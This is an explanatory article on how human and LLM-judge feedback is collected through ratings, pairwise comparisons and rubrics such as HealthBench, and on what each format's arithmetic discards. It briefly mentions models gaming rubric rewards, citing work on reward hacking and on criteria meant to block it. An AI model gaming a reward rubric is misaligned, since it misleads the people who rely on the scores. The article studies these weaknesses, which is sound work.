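# Rubrics, rating scales and pairwise comparisons in human feedback, and what they fail to capture

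## What are rubrics, rating scales and pairwise comparisons, and why is feedback collected with them?

Annotators, the people who judge AI outputs for training or evaluation, include crowd workers and specialists such as physicians. They usually record their judgments in a feedback format, a fixed form with a short list of possible entries, rather than in free prose. Three formats account for most of this feedback. A rating is a score for one output on an ordered scale, often 1 to 5. A pairwise comparison is a choice of the better of two outputs. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, each of which the annotator marks as met or not met.

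Developers need these judgments because a language model that has only been through its first stage of training just continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Anyone can see that this is a bad answer, but developers ask people to judge answers because nobody knows how to write a formula that catches everything bad about it.

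Developers usually use annotators' answers to train a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. They first train the model to respond to questions. They then collect annotators' judgments and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a reply to a prompt a single score, higher for replies that annotators would tend to prefer. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Annotators don't have to read these new replies. Their judgments affect the language model only through the score, which is based on whatever the feedback format recorded. The score is a proxy for quality, and Lambert warns that with too much training it keeps rising while the real quality of the replies peaks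 and then falls.

An LLM judge, a language model that marks outputs in place of a person, can also apply a rubric directly. In evaluation, its scores go into a results table. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models on these scores, mainly for prompts that have no checkable answer.

### Where the formats come from

The theory of pairwise comparison comes from psychology. In 1927, Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to place items on a scale using only choices between pairs. The more consistently people judge one weight heavier than another, the further apart the two weights sit on the scale. He meant the law to cover judgments of excellence too, such as the quality of specimens in an educational scale. Today, the public site Arena collects pairwise comparisons by showing visitors replies from two models and letting them pick the better one or declare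 a tie. Comparisons are also the most common data for training reward models. Lambert notes that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Rating scales are often called Likert scales after another American psychologist, Rensis Likert, who published a technique for measuring attitudes with them in 1932, though he did not invent them. Respondents marked how strongly they approved or disapproved of each statement in a series, and the researcher added up the marks. Strictly speaking, a Likert scale is that total, but in AI work people use the name for almost any single question with ordered answers. Lambert's sample scale for one reply runs from 1, "incorrect or unhelpful", to 5, "correct, clear, and notably helpful". The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply are a rating scale with two steps.

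These formats overlap. Many annotators record how strongly they prefer one reply to another, on five steps from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers also call this a Likert scale, but it is a comparison, since the number measures the gap between two replies, not how good either one is. Ratings can also be turned into comparisons. The makers of UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-generated judgments, did this by pairing the top-rated reply to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

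Rubrics come from education, where markers use them to judge every student's work by the same criteria. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow from education a way to classify rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores each dimension, such as accuracy or clarity, separately. An atomic rubric breaks quality into small statements, each either true or false of the reply.

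The best-known atomic rubrics in AI are those of HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025 for answers to health questions. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations, most of which were largely written by language models. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart, reports a total of 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors and safety risks. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest positive total available, and a model's score is its average over all conversations,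 according to *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026).

HealthBench is still in use. OpenAI's October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used its criteria and judge to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. OpenAI has since added a mental health conversation benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

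### One comment in three formats

In an invented example, a user has to give a toast at a brother's wedding a few months after their mother's death, and asks a chatbot whether to mention her. Reply A is a complete toast with a warm line about the mother. Reply B is three sentences long, offers sympathy and suggests asking the brother what he would like. An annotator comments that B is better if the wedding is weeks away and A is better if it is tonight, but the user gave no date.

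On a five-point scale, an annotator rates each reply separately. If two replies each seem about as good as a reply of that kind can be, the annotator gives both a 5.

The annotator has to choose on a comparison form. They reason that most people who ask this probably have some time left, so they pick B.

For the rubric, somebody wrote the criteria and set the points before seeing either reply. The annotator only marks what is there:

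| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives wording the user can use | 4 | met | not met |
| Acknowledges the loss | 2 | met | met |
| Suggests asking the brother | 2 | not met | met |
| Is brief | 1 | not met | met |
| Score | 9 | 6/9 | 5/9 |

The same annotator, with the same opinion, has now produced a draw, a win for B and a win for A. That opinion depended on the date of the wedding, which doesn't appear in any of the records.

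Small repairs do not help much. A tie button on the comparison form would record "equally good" and "it depends" as the same answer. Changing the rubric's points could change the winner (with usable wording at 2 points instead of 4, B wins by 5/7 to 4/7), but the result would still not show that the better reply depends on when the wedding is. Adding a criterion for asking about the date would leave A ahead, because neither reply asks and both would miss the points. To do better, the rubric's author would need to write the condition into the criteria, with one set of points for a wedding tonight and another for a wedding next month, which is possible but a lot of work for one toast.

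Gaps like the missing dates cause problems for real rubrics too. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a health question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree about whether a reply met a criterion. An invented case can show only that the formats may give different results. Experiments are needed to measure how often they do with real annotators.

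### Why developers use fixed forms anyway

The plainest reason for using these formats is cost. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference judgment in 2026 at around a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A smaller contract with a data vendor comes to about $500,000. Buyers paying that much want data they can put straight into their training software, and Lambert warns that data that doesn't fit the existing pipeline often becomes outdated before anyone uses it. Written feedback may be more informative, but it is also more complicated to collect.

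Rubrics are expensive to write, but applying them costs little. HealthBench needed hundreds of physicians to develop its criteria, which anyone could then reuse. *Does the Citation Matter?* sent 41,180 of them to GPT-4.1, each in its own request. Lambert estimates that a judgment from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

Fixed forms also make results comparable. Written comments on different models' replies, however thoughtful, do not add up to a ranking. Hisada and colleagues could rank 18 models because every model answered the same 79 consultations and was graded on the same criteria. But a fixed form is not enough by itself, because scores also depend on the judge. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, used a different LLM judge from OpenAI's to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the hard portion of HealthBench. The score was 27.4 points higher than the one OpenAI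 had published using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The project therefore compares models only under a single judge, which seems right.

Rubrics also make feedback easier to audit. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives transparency and reproducibility as reasons for the rubric form, and outsiders have made use of both. *Does the Citation Matter?* rescored its summaries without credit for advice to seek medical care, removing the criteria on that subject from both the points earned and the points available. Borgohain and Mariathas used 60,896 separate marks by 186 physicians to estimate how much of the variation came from the physician and how much from the criterion. With free comments, someone would first have had to sort the text into categories, and others could dispute the sorting.

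The last reason is technical. Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn a higher reward, and the reward is a number, so the algorithm can't directly use a comment like "It depends on the date." Lambert concedes that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into one, but someone has to reduce those preferences to a single judgment. Annotators who give a rating or comparison do this themselves, while they can see the replies and know why they hesitated. If they write free comments instead, an engineer or another model has to do it later from the text alone. Critics of fixed forms tend to overlook this advantage.

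### Reliability, validity and fidelity

How well a feedback format works depends on whether one needs reliability, validity or fidelity. Reliability is how consistently repeated judgments or different annotators give the same result. Validity is how well a score measures the quality its users want to measure. Fidelity is how much a reader can tell from the record about what an annotator judged and why.

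If ten annotators apply the rubric to the earlier toast example, they can all see that A contains usable wording and B does not, and that only B mentions asking the brother. They all give A 6/9 and B 5/9, so reliability is perfect. But if the wedding is a month away, the annotators themselves would consider B more useful. The rubric still ranks A higher all ten times, so it is not a valid measure of help to this user.

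The comparison does better in that situation, because the annotator picked B, which is a valid verdict for this user. But its fidelity is poor, because the dataset records only the letter. Someone who reads it later cannot tell whether the annotator liked the tact, the brevity or the advice, or that the choice would have flipped for a wedding tonight.

The comment, saved word for word, has high fidelity but may lack the other two qualities. A second annotator might write about tone and never think of the date, which would make comments an unreliable measure. Both annotators might also be wrong. If the brother has asked the family not to speak of their mother at the wedding, reply A is a bad toast regardless of the date.

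A real example also shows the difference between reliability and validity. Hisada and colleagues machine-translated HealthBench consultations into Japanese and had physicians adapt a second version to Japanese health care, for example by changing the emergency number to 119 and replacing American blood pressure guidelines with Japanese ones. An LLM judge then graded models under both versions. Re-grading with unchanged criteria changed 7.3% of verdicts, which is a matter of reliability. Where the adapted criteria differed from the translated ones, 17.7% of verdicts changed. Much of the increase is presumably a matter of validity, because the translated criteria had been measuring good care in another country. The ranking of the 18 models stayed much the same, so the translation would have been enough for a rough ranking, but not for judging whether a given answer was safe for a patient in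 Japan.

Low fidelity is not always a fault either. Thurstone (1929), in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, postulated that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object, noting that counting the legs of a table does not completely describe the table. For some purposes, the number of legs is enough. Likewise, a single letter, A or B, may be enough to count which of two models wins more often on Arena. More information is needed for training, because a model that learns from that letter will also answer people in particular circumstances, such as someone whose brother is getting married tonight.

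## What does each format record, and what does its arithmetic discard?

Each format has its own usual formula for turning an annotator's entry into a number, and part of the information loss happens at this step, after the annotator has finished.

### Ratings

The simplest way to learn from ratings is to train a reward model to predict them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 does this, so a 4 becomes 0.5 and a 7 becomes 1. The reward model produces a raw score f for each reply, which can be any number. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), squeezes f into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the model to make this error small on average:

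error = (σ(f) − rescaled rating)²

If the annotator gave a 6, which rescales to 0.83, and the model's squeezed score is 0.5, the squared error is 0.11. If the model's score were 0.67, the equivalent of a 5, the squared error would be 0.03.

Rescaling makes every step on the scale worth exactly one sixth, but the annotators' ratings only give an order. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a reply rated 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times worse than one rated 5 out of 5.

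The spacing between points on a rating scale can decide which model wins. Suppose an annotator rates two replies from each of two models on a five-point scale. Model A gets 4 and 4, model B gets 5 and 2, and A wins by an average of 4 to 3.5. But if the annotator saves the 5 for rare, outstanding replies, the step from 4 to 5 might be worth four times as much as any other step. The five points would then be worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and B would win by an average of 5 to 4, even though the annotator's ordering of the replies hasn't changed.

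Ordinal regression avoids assuming that the steps between ratings are equal. *WildReward* (2026), for instance, uses it to train a reward model on four levels of user feedback. The model still gives each reply one score, s, but training also fits the cut points that divide the scores into ratings. The chance of a rating of k or lower is σ(cut k − s). On a five-point scale with cuts at −2, −1, 0.5 and 3, a reply that scores 1.5 has an 82% chance of a 4 or lower and a 27% chance of a 3 or lower, which leaves 55% for a 4. The band for a 4 is 2.5 wide and the band for a 2 is 1 wide. This is better than assuming equal steps, but the width of a band shows how far a reply can improve before the annotator moves to the next number, not how much the improvement matters to anyone.

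Annotators also use different parts of the scale. Say Ana rates three replies 5, 6 and 7, and Ben rates the same three 1, 4 and 7. They agree about the order, but a model trained on both sets of ratings would get contradictory targets for the worst reply.

Real annotators differ at least this much. In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, Knowles and Lo (2024) studied a 2022 competition in which 17 people scored the same English-to-Japanese translations, in the same order, on a slider from 0 to 100. One annotator never went below 52, while most others gave some scores under 25. Another put 53 of 100 scores between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34, which are clusters close to tick marks on the slider. In earlier years, when the tick marks were at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the annotators who clustered their scores did so around those marks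 instead, so the scores partly reflect the slider's design as well as the annotators' opinions.

The standard repair is to normalise each annotator's scores, by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of spread:

z = (score − annotator's average) / annotator's standard deviation

Z-scoring gives Ana and Ben the same scores, −1.22, 0 and 1.22, because their ratings differ only in leniency and spread. Carla rates the same replies 1, 6 and 7, and her scores still differ from theirs, at −1.40, 0.51 and 0.89. She may think the worst reply is terrible and the other two nearly equal, or she may just dislike the middle of scales. As Knowles and Lo note, z-scores keep the shape of each annotator's distribution, so they can't remove this kind of difference.

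Normalising also cannot create agreement about which items are better. For the Japanese translations, the median rank correlation between two annotators was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation. In *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behavior by language models, some annotators' scores ranged from 0 to 120. After everyone's scores were standardised, the human annotators and an AI judge had a moderate correlation of 0.459.

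Normalising also discards information. Ana's lowest rating was a 5, perhaps because none of the replies was bad, and afterwards that 5 is indistinguishable from Ben's 1. This loses nothing of value if Ana is merely lenient, but if Ana is right, it removes a correct opinion that a rating can express and a comparison can't. The same thing happens to an annotator who receives a batch of good replies. Having everyone score a shared calibration set, as in the translation competition, helps with uneven batches but doesn't show whether Ana is lenient or right. It also takes up working time. The median annotator for Japanese completed only four more sets afterwards.

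### Comparisons

An annotator who only picks the better reply has no scale to misuse. The usual way to get scores out of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring B to A depends only on the difference:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A))

When the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. The difference in scores can be recovered from a percentage by taking the natural logarithm of the odds. If people prefer B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2.

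This assumption is stronger than it looks because the score differences have to add up. If B beats A 75% of the time and C beats B 75% of the time, each difference is 1.1, so C must score 2.2 higher than A and beat it 90% of the time. People's actual choices may not follow this pattern.

To train a reward model, developers make the following quantity small on average:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen reply) − r(rejected reply))

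The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.29 when the chosen reply is ahead by 1.1 and 1.39 when it is behind by 1.1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between replies to the same prompt. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a reply is acceptable, since it may be the better of two dangerous answers.

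An annotator who sees two equally dangerous answers might mark them "equal", if the form allows it. Bansal and colleagues removed these ties before training because their loss function requires a winner and a loser. This removes pairs of equally excellent replies along with pairs of equally terrible ones.

A choice also doesn't record how much better the preferred reply is. In principle, Bradley-Terry recovers this from how often people choose one reply over the other. But Whitfill and Slocum observe that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of replies, so there is no frequency to measure. A single choice is best fit by an infinitely large gap between the two replies' scores, so any finite gap the reward model learns comes from other, similar pairs.

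They have a second objection, which I think more data could not answer.

 

More comparisons would show how reliably people notice a difference, even a trivial one. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with it, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both preference rates are near 100%, so Bradley-Terry gives both improvements the same size.

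Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that sees only which reply won can always pick the most preferred model, however many comparisons it gets. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B is better by 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. B wins two of the three comparisons, though A is far more useful. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better reply, which records the strength of each preference. But they then divide each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so the results can't distinguish someone who cares more from someone who just writes bigger numbers.

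Some forms ask how strong a preference is, and developers have used the answer in several ways. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, using 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". For the HelpSteer2 dataset, Nvidia instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that these numbers were picked by intuition. Its method learns the thresholds between the levels from the data, as in ordinal regression for ratings, and predicts the annotator's answer to within one level about 85% of the time. But almost everyone reduces the graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF.

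The reason for a choice is missing as well, as with the wedding toast, and some reasons produce choices that no set of scores can fit. Take an annotator who compares replies on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever reply wins on at least two of the three:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose an annotator compares three responses in pairs, each time preferring the one that is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The rule is sensible and the annotator has followed it consistently, but no single score per response can represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

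Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what Bradley-Terry training produces in such cases. They show that hidden scores can explain the comparisons only if each reply can be assigned a positive number h such that the odds of B beating A are always h(B)/h(A). (The hidden score is the logarithm of h.) If such numbers exist, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must multiply to 1, because every h cancels. If each of these preferences holds 75% of the time, each has odds of 3 and the product is 27, so no hidden scores can explain the cycle.

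When no such numbers exist, training still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, these scores give the predicted percentages closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

That weighting can change the ranking. If the annotator above sees all three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives A, B and C the same score. The reward model then predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, although the annotator always makes the same one. If the annotator's preferences stay the same but the pairs A–B and B–C appear twice as often as A–C, the closest fit ranks A first, B second and C last. It predicts that A beats C 74% of the time, although the annotator always picks C over A.

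Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on two artificial sets of preferences, one that fits Bradley-Terry and one that doesn't. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted percentages were off by an average of 2.8 points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. More data brought both reward models close to the same target scores, but in the second case those scores did not fully describe the preferences.

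Bradley-Terry always fits if the winning and losing replies to a prompt are drawn independently, but it may not fit if someone made the winner by editing the loser. Developers can therefore treat dependent pairs as a warning sign, though data with such pairs can still happen to fit.

Even when suitable scores exist, comparisons may not determine them. If nobody compares A or B with C or D, directly or through other replies, the data don't show how the two groups' scores differ. Pukdee and colleagues call the relevant property connectivity, and measured it for four public datasets against a general-purpose test set. The two datasets that concentrate on safety had low connectivity, and reward models trained on them got 74% to 75% of the test pairs right. Models trained on the other two got 78% and 82%.

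### Rubrics

A rubric records some of the reasons that a comparison leaves out, but adding up the points discards them. In another invented example, a user writes that their father's speech is suddenly slurred and one of his arms is weak. One reply, two sentences long, tells the user to call an ambulance now because this could be a stroke. The other is a thorough article about strokes that never mentions an ambulance.

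| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | 5 | met | not met |
| Names stroke as a possible cause | 3 | met | met |
| Explains what doctors will check | 3 | not met | met |
| Lists risk factors | 2 | not met | met |
| Explains how to prevent strokes | 2 | not met | met |
| Suggests waiting to see if it passes | −5 | not met | not met |
| Score | 15 | 8/15 | 10/15 |

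The scores follow HealthBench's formula, which subtracts penalties from points earned and divides the result by the total positive points available. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this kind of weighted sum as the most common choice, and counts anything below 0 as 0. If the long reply also suggested waiting, its score would fall from 10/15 to 5/15. A reply that named stroke and suggested waiting would earn 3 points, lose 5 and score 0, the same as a reply that only suggested waiting.

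Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) handle negative criteria differently in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They give credit for avoiding each error and divide by the total of all points, ignoring minus signs. The short reply then gets 13/20 and the long one 15/20. A blank reply gets 5/20 because it doesn't suggest a wait.

The long reply wins under both formulas because its explanations, risk factors and prevention tips make up for leaving out the ambulance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. Raising the ambulance criterion from 5 points to 8 makes the short reply win by 11/18 to 10/18. But a criterion is safe from every combination of lesser merits only if it outweighs all the other positive criteria together. At most one criterion in a rubric can do that, so weights can't fully protect both when a patient needs two things.

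Compensation also occurs in real rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rubric score changed. Naming an extra medical item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer moved the score by about 1 point, so the last two changes are no bigger than noise. An answer could therefore lose its key recommendation, name an extra medical item and still score higher.

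A fixed weight also can't be positive for some prompts and negative for others. Suppose a developer uses one general rubric for all prompts, with a criterion for being direct. In an emergency, a direct reply is better, so the weight should be positive. For someone whose mother has just died, a brisk list of next steps is worse than a gentle reply, so the weight should be negative. A positive or negative weight is therefore wrong for one of these prompts, and a weight of zero leaves directness out of the score for both.

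Writing a new rubric for every prompt, as HealthBench does, lets the criteria fit the task. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write the criteria for each prompt before scoring. In its example, a student needs an essay on Napoleon's influence on Europe but gets a list of bullet points, because lists often went with good answers in the training data. Criteria written for that prompt can include analysis, but *CARMO* still combines the criterion scores in a weighted sum, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another.

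Vetoes deal with compensation more directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels some criteria essential and sets the whole score to zero if a reply fails one of them. It allows half credit, but two half-met essential criteria also bring the score to zero. *CARE* (2026) uses a similar veto for criteria designed to stop a model from gaming the rubric. If the ambulance criterion is essential, the long reply drops from 10/15 to 0 and the short one keeps its 8/15. But a zero doesn't show how badly a reply failed, so the article on strokes scores the same as a page of nonsense. A judge who misreads one essential criterion can also reduce a good reply's score to zero.

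*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes something in between. It sorts the criteria into a few groups, and a group earns its points only if the reply meets every criterion in it and avoids every error. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the reply contains. In the stroke example, one group worth 13 points could hold the criteria for the ambulance, the word "stroke" and not suggesting a wait, and another worth 7 could hold the three background criteria. The short reply now wins by 13/20 to 7/20. In the editing test, this method deducted 5.8 points for the needless test and 2.2 for the missing key advice. Points from one group can still offset the loss of another, so an article that never tells a stroke patient to go to hospital keeps 7 points out of 20.

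### Does every fixed rubric miss something?

Gupta and colleagues prove that for any finite list of criteria used for all prompts, there is some possible "true quality" of replies that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of those criteria. The best prediction of that quality from the rubric is the same number for every reply.

The directness problem is a small instance. Let half the prompts be emergencies and half be about grief, let half the replies to each be direct and half gentle, and let true quality be as follows:

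| | Emergency | Grief |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | +1 | −1 |
| Gentle reply | −1 | +1 |

Direct replies and gentle replies each average 0, as do replies to emergencies and replies about grief. A rubric with one criterion for directness and another for whether the prompt is an emergency therefore can't do better than scoring every reply 0, whatever the weights. Adding a third criterion, "direct in an emergency, gentle in grief", would fix this completely, but the theorem also applies to the longer list, with a different true quality.

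The general proof treats each criterion as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for every possible pair of prompt and reply. Ten criteria cover at most ten of these dimensions, so one can always choose a true quality at right angles to all ten, which means it has zero correlation with any of them. The proof only works if there are more dimensions than criteria, which is safe to assume because there are far more possible replies than anyone could write criteria for.

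The theorem is about weighted sums, so it doesn't directly cover vetoes or groups, but they have a similar limit. Eleven yes-or-no criteria allow only 2,048 patterns of marks, and any formula gives the same score to two replies with the same pattern.

None of this shows how often real rubrics fail. The proof constructs a true quality specifically so that the list of criteria will fail, and that quality may not resemble anything people care about. Physicians who write criteria choose them because they go with good care. Gupta and colleagues write that they don't intend the theorem to refute how fixed criteria perform in complex real settings. Chen and colleagues go a little further than the proof supports when they cite it as showing that fixed rubrics "struggle to approximate complex reward functions", since it establishes only that one failure exists.

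The theorem also gives prompt-specific rubrics less support than it first appears to. A rubric for one prompt is still a finite list, so the same construction yields a quality of the replies to that prompt that the rubric misses. *CARMO* informally conjectures that new criteria can get around the problem, but only sketches a proof.

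## Do people reach the same verdict when only the format changes?

In the wedding example, the annotator's single opinion produced a different result in each of the three formats. Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that the way someone asks a question can also change which option a person prefers in the first place.

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people can rank two bets differently when they choose between them than when they price each one. In a version of their design with invented amounts, a participant first chooses between a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 30% chance of winning $30. Both bets are worth $9 on average, and the participant takes the safer one. Later, the participant considers each bet alone and names the lowest price at which they would sell it. They ask $8 for the safer bet and $12 for the riskier one.

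These answers contradict each other. If the participant owned the riskier bet, they would refuse $11 for it. But they would swap it for the safer bet, which they prefer, and then sell that one for $8. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Careless mistakes should produce contradictions in both directions about equally often, but Lichtenstein and Slovic found mostly one kind, in which people chose the safer bet and put the higher price on the riskier one. They proposed that because a price is an amount of money, people naming a price start from the prize and don't adjust it enough for the odds, which they pay more attention to when choosing.

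In 1995 Slovic concluded more broadly that people often have no ready-made preferences and construct them while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators who judge AI outputs may do the same, particularly on ambiguous or value-laden questions. A pairwise comparison resembles choosing between bets, and a rating resembles pricing them. But chatbot replies have no prizes or odds, so the result for bets doesn't show that annotators also reverse their preferences.

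### Ratings against comparisons

Bansal and colleagues ran an early test on language models in 2023. They took 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small model built on Meta's LLaMA, and hired crowd workers to judge them. Some workers rated each reply alone from 1 to 7. Others saw both replies and picked the better one or marked them equal. Bansal and colleagues combined the answers of three workers per item, then turned the ratings into verdicts by letting the higher-rated reply win. These are the percentages of pairs that got each combination of verdicts:

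| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first reply | Comparison: second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first reply | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: second reply | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The verdicts differed for 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, which is the figure for GPT-3.5, the AI annotator in the same study.) Only 14.2% of the pairs were true reversals, where the two formats produced different winners. The conflict was much milder in another 45%, where one format produced a tie and the other a winner, as with the wedding toast. Rounding may have added some of these ties. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between annotators, they rounded average ratings to whole numbers, so 5.7 and 6.3 would both become 6.

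Verdicts from the two formats matched on 40.6% of pairs. If the formats were unrelated but kept the same shares of ties and wins, they would match on 33% by chance, so the observed agreement is about a ninth of the way from chance to perfect. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

But the workers changed along with the format. Thirteen gave the ratings and a different thirteen made the comparisons, and people disagree with each other even when they use the same form. Bansal and colleagues measured this by checking one worker's comparisons against the verdict of three others, with half credit when only one side recorded a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the two formats agree 63.1% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the second combines three people's answers on both sides,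 which removes some noise and could hide an effect of the format. Still, ties and ordinary disagreement between people could account for most of the 60% disagreement between formats.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people judge the same replies in both formats, at different times and in shuffled order. The 33 participants, all graduate students in computer science, judged 720 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. In one format, they gave a rating from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better reply, or "none", and indicated how much better it was.

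The students' own verdicts matched across formats 60% of the time. In 12% of cases the same student named opposite winners, and in the remaining 28% one form gave a tie. Two different students using the same form did no better:

| Who judged the pair | Same verdict | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| One student, both formats | 60% | 12% |
| Two students, both using ratings | 54% | 14% |
| Two students, both using comparisons | 59% | 19% |

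Changing the form therefore changed a student's verdicts nearly as much as giving the same form to someone else. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and comparisons may measure different things that happen to be correlated. That is possible, but some of the 12% must be the ordinary inconsistency of a student who judges 80 replies, gets tired, and sees some of them differently a week later. How much is unknown, because nobody in the experiment answered the same form twice.

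Their other evidence has a similar weakness. They called an item ambiguous if its two annotators differed by at least 3 points, and found that the two formats produced mostly different sets of ambiguous items, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They take this to mean that difficulty depends more on the format than on the replies. But with only two annotators per item, chance decides whether a borderline item produces a big disagreement, so the overlap would be low even if every difficult item were difficult in both formats.

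### Why would the format matter?

Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their answers. In one example, people making comparisons preferred a reply because it was dense with information, and found the other reply dull. People giving ratings marked the same reply down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes an example that went the other way, with raters rewarding density and people making comparisons caring more about accuracy. Annotators seem to attend to different qualities in different formats, but a handful of explanations doesn't establish a consistent direction like the one in the experiment with bets.

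Bansal and colleagues also tested a third format, in which annotators saw both replies together and rated each from 1 to 7. When the researchers converted these ratings into winners and ties, the results differed from those of the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, even though the scale was the same. Seeing a rival reply may matter more than whether the annotator gives a rating or picks a winner, since a dull answer can seem adequate until a livelier one appears beside it.

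Bansal and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer trains on one format and evaluates with another. They trained one reward model on ratings and one on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 because human labels were too expensive to collect in bulk. Alpaca then generated 64 replies to each of 553 new prompts, and the reply each reward model scored highest was compared with one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

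When crowd workers judged these contests by comparison, replies chosen at random won 33.9% of the time, those chosen with the ratings-trained model 39.2%, and those chosen with the comparison-trained model 45.1%. When the workers gave ratings instead, the ratings-trained model gained 5.0 points over random choice and the comparison-trained model gained 4.3. With 553 prompts, that difference is too small to count as a win. The comparison-trained model's lead of about 6 points under comparisons became a draw under ratings, which should worry anyone who reports results from only one format.

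### When more than one answer is reasonable

A rating and a comparison differ in several ways. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study a smaller change in format. In a forced choice, the annotator must pick one option, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". In a response set, the annotator ticks every option that seems reasonable. Someone who thinks a joke could fairly be judged either way ticks both.

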